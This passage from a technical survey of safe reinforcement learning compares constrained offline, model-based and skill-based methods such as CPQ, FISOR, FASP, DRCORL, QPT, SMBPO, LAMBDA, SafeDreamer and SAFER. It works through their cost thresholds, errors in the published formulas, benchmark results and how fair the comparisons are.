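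Comparing $Q_c$ with 20 directly would cause the opposite problem. A steady cost of 0.2 per step gives a $Q_c$ of 20, which passes, but adds up to 200 over the episode, ten times the limit. Interpreting a CPQ score, including one from OSRL, the code library of Liu and colleagues, therefore requires knowing which threshold the code used.

FISOR instead handles states with no safe action by first learning which states are feasible, meaning that the agent can still stay safe from there. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* describes a policy that then maximizes reward in feasible states and minimizes risk in the others. In the crowd, such a policy should prefer the route with a cost of 5 to the one with a cost of 50. FISOR still aims for no violations at all, so it may give up reward that a limit on average cost would allow.

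FISOR did much better than CPQ in the 38-task comparison by Hu and colleagues. FISOR stayed within the limit on 33 tasks and CPQ on 27. Of these safe policies, 27 of FISOR's had a reward above 0.04, compared with 15 of CPQ's. On the MetaDrive driving tasks, FISOR's average reward was 0.49 and CPQ's was −0.05. FISOR's worst violations were in Safety-Gymnasium's circling tasks, with normalized costs of 12.80 and 11.79 for the point robot.

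These figures come from a competing paper, and other evaluations differ. On AntRun, for example, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* reports a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 2.31 for FISOR, while Hu and colleagues report 0.52 and 0.83, which changes FISOR's rating from unsafe to safe.

Training FISOR takes about 45 minutes for 1 million gradient steps on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Its policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by removing random noise over several steps. Guo and colleagues note that this takes at least 10 steps per action even with faster sampling methods, whereas CPQ's policy needs one pass through a small network.

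### Negative rewards make unsafe actions attractive

Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, but many tasks give negative rewards, for instance for each second that passes.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. A safe route has $Q_r=-8$, and an unsafe shortcut has $Q_r=-5$. CPQ changes the shortcut's value to 0, so its advantage over the safe route grows from 3 to 8. The backup also favors the shortcut. One step earlier, the target is −1 if the policy takes the shortcut and $-1+0.99\times(-8)=-8.92$ if it takes the safe route. The policy would therefore learn to prefer actions that CPQ had classified as unsafe.

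Adding a constant to every reward can solve this when all episodes have the same length. It doesn't work when reaching the goal ends the episode. Adding 1 per step here would make every reward zero, and the robot would have no reason to reach its goal. (CPQ's negative scores on DSRL are not evidence of this problem, because the benchmark rescales rewards.)

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* introduced FASP, an offline algorithm that replaces zero with a ceiling based on the rewards in the task. If an unsafe action leads to a violation within $H$ steps, the ceiling must satisfy

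$$\epsilon_r<r_{\max}-\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}.$$

With rewards between −1 and 0, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=14$, the ceiling is about −1.15. This is below the worst ordinary reward of −1, so the rule also works when rewards are negative.

The published formulas need two corrections. First, the proof treats $\epsilon_r$ as a reward received at every step after the violation, but the training objective applies it to $Q_r$, which is a discounted sum over many steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, a safe action that leads to losing 1 point per step forever has $Q_r=-100$, so a ceiling of −1.15 on $Q_r$ would still rank the unsafe action higher. Dividing the ceiling by $1-\gamma$ lowers it to about −115, which is below −100. Second, the penalty in the reward critic's objective has the wrong sign, so minimizing the objective as printed would raise the values of unsafe actions. The sign error may be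 only a misprint, since FASP's policies were safe in the experiments.

### No direction back to safety

If every action that CPQ samples in a state fails the cost test, the policy update for that state is zero. An action with an estimated cost of 31 scores the same as one with a cost of 300. Under a Lagrangian objective, the first action's penalty would be lower by $269\lambda$, so the update would still shift the policy toward the first action.

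The policy can also get stuck when some actions still pass CPQ's test. The pseudocode in Xu and colleagues' paper includes a policy gradient but doesn't specify how to calculate it. One method raises the probability of sampled actions in proportion to their scores. Another, standard in SAC and TD3, differentiates the score with respect to the action. The second method doesn't work properly with CPQ's test because the indicator is constant on each side of the limit, so its derivative doesn't capture the drop at the limit.

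Suppose the action is a speed $a$, with $Q_r=2a$, $Q_c=10a$ and a limit of 30. Speeds up to 3 pass. The policy chooses speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so half its actions pass. The true effect of raising the mean is

$$0.5\times2-6\times3.99\approx-22.9.$$

The first term is the extra reward from accepted actions. The second is the loss from pushing more actions over the limit, where each loses a score of 6. The true gradient therefore slows the robot down. Differentiating only through the action leaves out the second term and gives +1, so the robot speeds up until almost no sampled action is accepted, and then stops learning. It can end up over the limit even if both critics are exact, so the policy loss in OSRL, or in any other CPQ implementation, is worth checking in the same way as the limit.

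Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by optimizing cost directly. Their algorithm, Diffusion-Regularized Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning (DRCORL), compares the policy's *average* estimated cost with the limit and then chooses a direction for the update:

- If the cost is clearly below the limit, the policy follows the reward gradient.
- If the cost is clearly above it, the policy follows the gradient that reduces cost.
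- If the cost is near the limit, the policy combines the two gradients.

When the gradients conflict, DRCORL removes the part of each that opposes the other, then averages the results. Suppose the reward gradient is $(1,0)$ and the cost-reducing gradient is $(-1,1)$. Removing the opposing parts leaves $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$. Their average is $(0.25,0.75)$, so a small enough step in that direction should improve both objectives. In the speed example, DRCORL would slow the robot down once its cost was clearly over the limit. Because it tests the average cost, it also allows the robot's costly trips through the crowd.

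DRCORL also includes a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. This brings back the conflict that CPQ was designed to avoid, but in a milder form, because DRCORL penalizes distance from the data instead of imposing a fixed bound, and its distance measure lets the policy concentrate on one part of the data. If half the recorded actions are safe, choosing only those adds a KL divergence of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. A strong penalty could still hold the policy near unsafe behaviour.

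Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy's cost can exceed the cost of the recorded behaviour, but the bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a KL divergence of 0.01, it allows an excess of more than 1,400 times the highest single-step cost, although no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100 times that single-step cost.

The main experiment covers four robots with speed limits and an episode limit of 10. Each cell gives the normalized reward and cost.

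| Task | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71 / 14.70 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

DRCORL was safe on every task and earned higher rewards than CPQ. On Walker2d, BCQ-Lag did slightly better than DRCORL, with a reward of 0.80 and a cost of 0.07. DRCORL also stayed within limits of 10, 20 and 30 in a separate test. These results are strong but cover only speed-limit tasks, which tend to give the critic clearer evidence about cost than tasks with occasional collisions.

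DRCORL needs a pretrained diffusion model and pretrained critics, but after training, a simpler policy chooses the actions. This makes it faster to run than diffusion and transformer policies, though slower than CPQ.

### Too few costly examples

CPQ's checks for unfamiliar actions don't help when the dataset understates the cost of a familiar one. Suppose an action causes a collision 5% of the time, and each collision has a cost of 100. The action's true expected cost is 5, above a limit of 2. If the dataset contains 20 examples of the action, the chance that none ends in a collision is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If none does, a critic that fits the data exactly estimates a cost of zero, and CPQ accepts the action.

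The risk grows when the policy has many such actions to choose from. With 10 equally dangerous actions, the chance that at least one has no recorded violations is about 99%. Training can then favour that action because it looks safe.

When costs are rare, the critic also has few costly transitions to learn from. If 1 transition in 10,000 has a cost, a random batch of 256 contains a costly transition only 2.5% of the time. This scarcity could lead the critic to underestimate costs, but the calculation doesn't show how much scarcity contributed to CPQ's violations on DSRL.

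DRCORL counters underestimation of cost by raising the estimated cost of actions that the policy chooses. Like CAL, it also checks safety with an upper confidence bound on cost, which adds the same kind of caution. The bound may not help when the recorded data are misleading, though, because critics that learn from the same 20 harmless examples can all estimate a cost near zero.

FASP makes more use of each recorded violation. For every recorded step, it calculates a feasibility score, the largest discounted cost within the next $H$ steps:

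$$F(s,a)=\max_{0\le t<H}\gamma_F^{\,t}\,c(s_t,a_t).$$

The score averages these maxima over the recorded sequences that start from the same state and action. With a discount factor $\gamma_F$ of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, a collision with a cost of 1 yields 14 unsafe examples, one for its own step and one for each of the previous 13.

FASP also generates new state-action pairs with an autoencoder. A classifier trained on the feasibility labels picks out the generated pairs that look unsafe. To create unfamiliar pairs, FASP gives the autoencoder scores slightly outside the recorded range as input. It keeps a pair as out-of-distribution if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, for example with a larger error than 95% of the training data. A cutoff this high should misclassify fewer familiar actions than CPQ's, which is at the 75th percentile. FASP then raises the estimated cost of both the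 unsafe and the unfamiliar pairs and lowers their estimated reward.

FASP's labels can be too pessimistic. A robot might collide because of a poor final turn, even though it could still have avoided the obstacle two steps earlier, but FASP marks those earlier steps as unsafe too. Marking more steps before each collision makes this error more likely, as the following results suggest. The columns show how many steps one collision marks as unsafe, and each cell gives reward and cost.

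| Task | 1 step | 6 steps | 14 steps | 24 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1.03 / 2.40 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.62 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 0.00 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.29 / 0.03 |
| AntVelocity | 1.21 / 2.66 | 0.89 / 1.22 | 0.83 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

(The paper gives 32 steps for the last column, but its formula gives 45 at the score threshold of 0.10.) A horizon of six steps worked best on CarCircle, and 14 worked best on the other two tasks. With the longest horizon, FASP produced a perfectly safe but useless policy on AntVelocity, like the worst of CPQ's cautious policies. The horizon therefore needs tuning, which is difficult without a simulator.

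FASP stayed within the cost limit on all nine running, circling and speed-limit tasks. Its average reward was 0.72 and its average cost 0.08, compared with 0.16 and 2.70 for CPQ. The gap in cost is partly due to HopperVelocity, where CPQ had a cost of 15.31. Without that task, CPQ's average cost would fall to 1.13. On CarCircle, CPQ stayed within the limit and got a slightly higher reward than FASP. The main comparison leaves out the Button tasks, where CPQ had some of its worst violations.

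In three driving tasks, FASP stayed safe when trained on smaller shares of the data, while BC-Safe exceeded the limit with a quarter of the data. This supports the claim that FASP's extra examples help when data is scarce. FASP needs more computation than CPQ because it uses ensembles of four critics, an autoencoder and a classifier. It also trains for longer, with 2 million training steps and 1 million warm-up steps in its listed settings, compared with 500,000 training steps in CPQ's original experiment.

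FASP uses a Lagrange multiplier in its policy update, although Xu and colleagues found that a multiplier worked badly with CPQ's inflated cost estimates. It may work better in FASP because FASP inflates the costs of fewer familiar actions, but the experiments don't test this.

### Choosing among actions from an imitation model

The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) of Hu and colleagues relies more on imitation. Like CDT, it predicts an action from recent history and from the reward and cost that remain to be collected. During training, QPT adds two terms to the imitation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$:

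$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}-\alpha_1\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r]+\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c].$$

The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the importance of reward and cost. Unlike CPQ's objective, this loss still favours a cost of 31 over one of 300 when both exceed the limit. An inflated cost estimate also cannot remove future reward, because the two critics learn separately.

QPT applies its cost test only when it acts. It generates up to 50 candidate actions with the transformer by varying the target reward, discards those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining allowance, and takes the remaining action with the highest $Q_r$. If the limit is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 8, an action must have an estimated future cost below 2. As with CDT, a designer can change the starting allowance without retraining.

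This test still depends on the cost critic, and QPT adds no protection against underestimating cost. Its backup takes the smaller of two cost estimates, an optimistic choice that Xu and colleagues deliberately avoided.

Hu and colleagues report these average rewards and costs at a limit of 10:

| Algorithm | Safety-Gymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
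| CPQ | 0.24 / 3.45 | 0.39 / 0.29 | −0.05 / 0.06 | 27 |
| BC-Safe | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.13 | 37 |
| FISOR | 0.31 / 2.01 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.49 / 0.20 | 33 |
| QPT | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 38 |

(The paper lists CPQ's average MetaDrive cost as 0.10, but the nine task scores average 0.06.)

QPT's clearest advantage over BC-Safe is its reward on the driving tasks. On three of the four Button tasks, its reward was negative and lower than BC-Safe's, so it is no better at avoiding useless policies there. QPT's safety record is perfect, but its cost was between 0.90 and 0.99 on 13 tasks, and Hu and colleagues selected configurations by their test results. Some of these policies could well exceed the limit in a fresh set of episodes.

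Tests of QPT's components show that a cost penalty can easily make a policy too cautious. On HopperVelocity, a version with only the cost term had a reward of 0.15 and a cost of 0.22, while one with only the reward term had 0.85 and 0.99. The complete method reached 0.88 and 0.45. Some of this gain came from relabelling safe episodes with more ambitious targets, a technique taken from CDT, rather than from the critics. Relabelling had already raised the reward from 0.04 to 0.54 and brought the cost within the limit.

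The benefit of comparing 50 actions is less clear. On one driving task, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 50 changed the reward from 0.49 to 0.50 and the cost from 0.84 to 0.81, and 100 candidates lowered the reward to 0.48. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. A graphics card can process the candidates together, but each decision still requires a transformer pass and repeated critic estimates, which may be too slow for a small robot.

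## Model-based methods and how they compare

A model-based method learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the agent can practise in simulation. If the model predicts that a delivery robot will roll over the edge of a staircase, the policy can learn to brake without a real fall. Model-free methods, which include most of the baselines described so far, have to learn about danger from recorded failures. Papers often report that model-based methods earn more reward with fewer violations and less real data, but the comparisons are rarely made under equal conditions.

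### Short simulations from real states

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) introduced Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They assume that looking a short way ahead is enough to avoid most failures. A driver, for example, only needs to look as far ahead as the car's stopping distance. Short simulations also limit compounding error, which arises because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction.

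SMBPO adds safety to MBPO, a model-based method built on SAC. One cycle has four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the transitions.
2. An ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the next state and reward from all the real data. The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions differ.
3. Starting from stored real states, the algorithm simulates 10 steps of the current policy. It picks one network at random for each step.
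4. The reward critics and the policy learn from batches that are 10% real and 90% simulated.

In SMBPO, the designer supplies a function that labels each state as safe or unsafe. The algorithm treats every unsafe state, real or simulated, as a trap that the agent never leaves and that gives a reward of $-C$ per step, so the trap's value is $-C/(1-\gamma)$. SMBPO uses no cost critic or multiplier because the agent learns to avoid the trap through the reward critic.

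### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an action makes failure unavoidable, and the failure comes at most $H$ steps later. At best, the agent earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then falls into the trap, whose value is discounted by $\gamma^H$. The upper limit on the action's value is therefore

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}\;-\;\gamma^H\,\frac{C}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can still avoid failure forever, so the action is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action always has the higher value if

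$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}.$$

For example, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=10$. Then $\gamma^{10}\approx0.904$, and $C$ must exceed $1/0.904-1\approx0.106$. At this threshold, the trap is worth about −10.57 because the penalty repeats forever. Ten steps of maximum reward are worth 9.56, and the trap, discounted by ten steps, subtracts $0.904\times10.57\approx9.56$. The reckless action is therefore worth exactly zero, the same as the least rewarding safe behaviour. If failure could take 100 steps, $C$ would have to exceed 1.73.

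(The paper counts $H$ from the state where failure has become unavoidable, which the agent reaches one step after the fatal action. The exponent in its proof should therefore be $H+1$, which raises the bound in this example to 0.117.)

FASP's ceiling on the reward of unsafe actions is the same bound with the sign reversed. SMBPO's critic uses the full value $-C/(1-\gamma)$, so it avoids the scaling error in FASP's published objective.

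The derivation assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the designer can identify every unsafe state, that some finite $H$ covers every failure, and that the values are exact. Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result for a learned model. If the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the backup uses the worst state in that set, the agent acts safely wherever some action has a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. In unfamiliar states, the set may be so wide that no action meets this threshold, and the theorem then does not guarantee safety.

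The practical algorithm averages over the networks instead of taking the worst prediction, because averaging worked better in experiments. It also calculates $C$ from the rewards seen so far, so the penalty may be too small early in training.

An appendix extends the penalty to random environments, but the extension doesn't work as written. The appendix counts an action as safe if the agent can keep the probability of failure below $p$, and assumes that any other action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The resulting condition on $C$ requires $q\gamma^H>p$, but the appendix notes that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so no penalty meets the condition when rewards are non-negative. Raising $C$ also lowers the guaranteed value of "safe" actions, since they may fail with probability close to $p$.

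### SMBPO against safety critics

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, which must not fall, and HalfCheetah, whose head must not touch the ground. The agent earned reward for moving forwards, and a violation ended the episode. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have indirectly discouraged falling.

The experiments compared SMBPO with four model-free baselines (the model-free version of Recovery RL, SQRL, a Lagrangian method and RCPO) and with MBPO, which has the same kind of model but no penalty. Each algorithm had five training runs. SMBPO earned similar or higher rewards than the model-free baselines with a fraction of their violations. The paper shows this only as curves of reward against total violations, so it gives no exact ratio.

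MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations, which suggests that a model alone doesn't make exploration safe. In a separate test, larger values of $C$ reduced violations and slowed learning. But the experiment doesn't include SAC with the same penalty and without a model. That agent could also treat unsafe states it actually reached as traps, so it is unclear how much of SMBPO's advantage comes from simulation.

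The settings of the safety critics may also have weakened the baselines. The search covered discount factors of 0.5 to 0.7 and risk thresholds of 0.2 to 0.4. According to the look-ahead formula for safety critics, critics with the chosen values react to a failure that is certain to happen only when it is one to three steps away, and no combination in the search would let them react more than four steps ahead. SMBPO simulated ten steps. The search followed the tuning procedure of the Recovery RL paper, but it leaves open whether a safety critic that looked further ahead would have done better. This matters for later work because SMBPO is now a baseline itself, including for skill-based planning.

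### World models from camera images

SMBPO's networks predict joint positions and speeds. A robot with a camera needs a world model, which compresses each image into a short code and predicts how the code will change. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which uses a world model and tracks uncertainty about it. LAMBDA draws five plausible models, simulates 15 steps in each, and uses the highest estimate of reward to encourage exploration and the highest estimate of cost to discourage risk. It learns reward and cost critics from the simulated data and enforces the cost limit with an augmented Lagrangian, as CAL does.

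As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table shows scores averaged over the tasks. Reward and excess cost are both relative to PPO without a constraint, so a reward of 1 equals PPO's. Excess cost counts only cost above the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward, all six tasks | Reward without DoggoGoal1 | Excess cost, all six tasks | Cost rate during training |
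|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 1.53 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| CPO | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

LAMBDA was the only method that stayed within the limit on every task. Much of its lead in average reward comes from DoggoGoal1, a task with a four-legged robot, where it scored 5.40 and every baseline scored below zero. Without that task, its average reward was still about twice that of the better Lagrangian method. Its cost per training step was slightly higher than that of both Lagrangian methods, so any saving in total training cost came from needing fewer steps.

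On PointPush1, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.71 and LAMBDA only 0.20. LAMBDA used camera images, in which the box it was pushing hid the goal, while the baselines used a simulated distance sensor that objects don't block. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed SafeDreamer to allow almost no constraint violations. One version plans before every action. It simulates hundreds of action sequences, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, and refines the most rewarding of the rest. If too few sequences meet the limit, it minimizes predicted cost instead. A faster version acts without planning, using a policy trained inside the world model with an augmented Lagrangian.

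On five camera-based tasks, the faster version of SafeDreamer earned rewards similar to those of LAMBDA and other model-based methods, with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA with a cost limit of 2, although its designers had used 25. They compared SafeDreamer with model-free Lagrangian methods on only two tasks, both of which used sensor readings instead of images. The learning curves show that the Lagrangian methods reduced cost but had difficulty raising reward, while SafeDreamer achieved lower cost and higher reward.

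The low limit may have contributed to this result. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) later ran PPO-Lagrangian at both limits. On CarGoal1, one of SafeDreamer's two sensor tasks, its reward was 18.4 at a limit of 25 and 3.5 at a limit of 2. The lower limit is a legitimate test of near-zero cost, but results there are little guide to how Lagrangian methods perform at the limit researchers usually tune them for.

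### Missed dangers and excess caution

Suppose a robot is 2 metres from the edge of a staircase and a ten-step plan would carry it 2.05 metres. A model that underestimates movement by 5% predicts 1.95 metres, so the plan looks safe and the robot falls. If another plan would carry the robot 1.95 metres, a model that overestimates movement by 5% predicts a fall, and the robot rejects a safe plan. The fall produces data that can correct the underestimate, but the overestimate may persist because the robot never goes close enough to the edge to discover the error.

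Planning makes missed dangers more likely for the same reason that choosing the lowest of several cost estimates does. If a model wrongly predicts that 1% of dangerous plans are safe, a planner that considers 500 dangerous plans will find about five that look safe. It will choose one of these if that plan has the highest predicted reward.

Longer simulations increase both kinds of error. If a prediction error grows by 10% per step, it is 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and 117 times as large after 50. But short simulations can miss dangers after their last step. In an example from Latyshev and colleagues, each three-step plan can meet its cost limit of 1 while a 200-step episode accumulates about 70 violations. Adding a cost critic at the end of the simulation accounts for later costs, but brings back the estimation errors of model-free methods.

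The cost predictor can be wrong even when the predicted movement is right. Latyshev and colleagues found that short-horizon cost predictions were too low early in training because the data contained few violations. In SafeDreamer, giving unsafe examples more weight seemed to help reduce cost. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct its observations, cost no longer fell, probably because the compressed representation lost details of nearby hazards.

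Small overestimates of cost can stop a planner from acting usefully. SafeDreamer estimates the cost of a whole episode by scaling up the average predicted cost of a short simulation, so an error of 0.002 per step becomes a cost of 2 over 1,000 steps. With a limit of zero, the planner would reject every plan, even in a completely safe place. Huang and colleagues therefore set the limit to 2 for the camera tasks.

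Pessimism about the model makes an agent miss fewer dangers but act more cautiously. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOOPER, which adds a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is already safe. The agent explores until the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cautious policy's future cost, reaches the limit, then switches to the cautious policy.

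Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER is safe throughout training with high probability, but the proof needs a very large penalty on uncertainty. For a state with four dimensions, $\gamma=0.99$, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all other constants set to 1, the weight on uncertainty is about 3,000, so an uncertainty of only 0.001 adds 3 to the cost of every step. The guarantee fails if the model is overconfident. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a new neural network model is usually poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty doesn't match its actual errors, and therefore trains the model on recorded data before the agent starts to explore.

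### Where value-based methods have caught up

The comparison by Latyshev and colleagues includes both kinds of method. Their algorithm, SPOWL, plans three steps ahead with a learned model and also trains a safe policy. It uses the planned action only if the critics estimate that its reward is at least as high as that of the policy's own action and its cost is no higher. CVPO is the off-policy, model-free baseline. All methods used sensor readings and trained for 5 million steps. Each table cell gives reward and cost per episode, and CVPO and PPO-Lagrangian had a cost limit of 25.

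| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | CVPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 15.3 / 22.9 | 14.5 / 19.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 2.0 / 22.6 | 2.0 / 33.7 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 10.4 / 25.8 | 4.4 / 24.2 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.1 / 53.6 | 3.7 / 33.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 20.2 / 34.8 | 18.4 / 30.5 |
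| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 4.3 / 41.5 | 5.1 / 23.6 |

CVPO matched SPOWL's reward only on PointButton1, where its cost was about ten times SPOWL's and more than twice its own limit. CVPO had the looser limit, which should have helped it get more reward, so the difference in limits doesn't explain SPOWL's lead. CVPO compares better with SafeDreamer. On PointGoal1, it got slightly more reward than SafeDreamer while staying within its cost limit, though both methods' results varied widely between runs.

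SafeDreamer earned almost no reward on three tasks. On AntGoal1 it couldn't collect data properly, because its code requires episodes longer than 16 steps and the task can end sooner. This is an implementation problem and shouldn't count against world models in general. Latyshev and colleagues write that the model-free methods learned DoggoGoal1, but their table shows zero reward for all of them.

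SPOWL's training also involved real violations. On PointGoal1, its average cost during training was 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 over 5 million steps. CVPO's was more than twice as high.

Value-based methods have come closer to model-based ones in how much real data they need. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), CVPO and CSC trained for 2 million steps on two Safety Gym tasks, the same budget as SafeDreamer's main experiment. Both methods became more sample-efficient when the agents were given a learned description of how safe each state is. CAL and COX-Q are also sample-efficient, but their results don't show how they compare with SPOWL. Li and colleagues leave model-based methods out of their survey of earlier work because of "fundamental differences", and SPOWL's comparison includes neither CAL nor COX-Q. *SGPC* (2026) tests two new off-policy methods on eight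 tasks against five model-free, off-policy baselines.

### What a comparison has to hold equal

The number of real steps should include any practice or recorded data that an algorithm receives before the main experiment. The choice of baseline also matters. LAMBDA's main comparison used only on-policy baselines, so some of its advantage may come from reusing old data, which SAC-Lagrangian can do without a model. The paper is also unclear about how many steps the baselines took. According to the main text, every method's results were recorded after 1 or 2 million steps, but the learning curves mark the baselines' scores after 10 million steps, or 100 million for DoggoGoal1.

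The computation needed for each gradient step varies widely between methods. LAMBDA makes 100 updates per 1,000-step episode, whereas CAL makes up to 20,000 over the same number of steps. But LAMBDA's updates use 12 million simulated steps per episode, or 12,000 for every real one. Training LAMBDA for a million real steps takes about 18 hours on one graphics card, although a real wheeled robot would take only 30 to 60 minutes to perform those steps. A run of SMBPO takes up to 72 hours. The extra computation may be worthwhile where real data is hard to collect, but a fair test should also let the model-free baseline use the extra computing time, for example for more updates, additional critics or a wider search over settings. Planning also requires computation at every decision, which may rule it out for a fast robot.

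Prior data can matter as much as the algorithm. Recovery RL and SQRL were designed to learn from examples of failure before the main task, but the description of SMBPO's experiments doesn't mention giving them any. SOOPER needs a safe policy to start with, so a baseline that starts from random behaviour would be at a disadvantage. The baseline should start from the same policy or learn from the same data.

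Some model-based methods also have an advantage that is easier to overlook, which is knowledge of unsafe states. SMBPO's designer tells it which states are unsafe, so it can recognize a fall in simulation before the robot has ever fallen. *SafeDojo* (2026) classifies SMBPO as a method that prevents violations in advance but relies on a hand-written safety signal. On the sensor tasks, SafeDreamer also calculates cost from its predicted observations instead of using its learned cost predictor. The model-free baselines receive a cost only after a real violation. An engineer who can write a rule for identifying unsafe states has good reason to use it, but an experiment that gives the rule to only one method can't separate its benefit from the benefit of the model. Running the model-based method again with a learned cost predictor would help separate them.

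## Skill-based planning and the comparison in which constrained Q-learning stalled

A skill-based method lets its policy choose a short sequence of actions as a single decision. Safe Skill Planning (SSkP) learns such sequences from recorded behaviour and estimates their risk before the agent executes them. In its main experiment, SSkP did better than Recovery RL, SMBPO and CPQ on most tasks. The version of CPQ tested there ended with very low reward, but the experiment gives too little information to explain why.

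### Learning skills from recorded behaviour

Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, introduced Skill-Prior RL (SPiRL), which supplies the skill model for SSkP. A skill is a sequence of $H$ consecutive actions, and SPiRL trains three networks on recorded sequences:

- The encoder compresses a sequence into a vector $z$.
- The decoder turns $z$ back into $H$ actions.
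- The skill prior predicts which skills are likely in the current state.

The encoder and decoder maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(a_{1:H}\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(z\mid a_{1:H})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big],$$

where $\beta$ weights the second term. CPQ's autoencoder has the same kind of objective, but it encodes one action at a time and also uses the state.

For a new task, SAC learns a policy that outputs $z$. SPiRL replaces SAC's bonus for randomness with a penalty for departing from the skill prior. A robot arm that already holds a kettle therefore tries lifting it more often than sweeping the table. The recorded data needs no rewards, so the same skills can be used for many tasks.

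Pertsch and colleagues tested SPiRL on maze navigation, block stacking and a simulated kitchen, with three runs each. Agents with skills but no prior did not perform well, and neither did agents with a prior over single actions.

Skills reduce the number of decisions before a distant reward. With skills of $H=10$ actions, an episode of 1,000 steps contains only 100 decisions, so information about a reward at the end needs about 100 backups to reach the start instead of 1,000. However, SPiRL's decoder doesn't receive the current state, so if a hopping robot stumbles on the second step of a skill, the remaining eight actions stay the same. Pertsch and colleagues tried giving the decoder the state, but learning on new tasks became less stable.

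### Safe demonstrations can produce unsafe skills

SPiRL does not account for cost. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) argue in *SAFER* that training it only on safe recordings can backfire. A model trained without examples of unsafe actions may not learn to assign them a low probability, and generative models sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to their own training data.

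SAFER therefore learns from labelled examples of both kinds. It infers a safety variable $v$ from recent states, which might record where an obstacle was before the robot's arm hid it. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\log p(a_{\text{safe}}\mid s,v)-w\log p(a_{\text{unsafe}}\mid s,v)\big]-D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $w$ sets the weight on unsafe examples and the last term keeps the distribution of $v$ close to a fixed prior. The objective rewards the model for making safe actions likely and unsafe ones unlikely. The second term can grow without limit as the probability of an unsafe action approaches zero, so SAFER freezes it if it starts to diverge.

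The policy then chooses a vector, which SAFER decodes into an action. Vectors near zero correspond to the most likely actions, so SAFER restricts the policy to a range around zero that contains few unsafe actions in the labelled data. In the main experiment, the range allowed up to 15% unsafe actions. Slack and colleagues call these decoded actions skills, but each vector produces only one action, whereas a SPiRL skill produces several.

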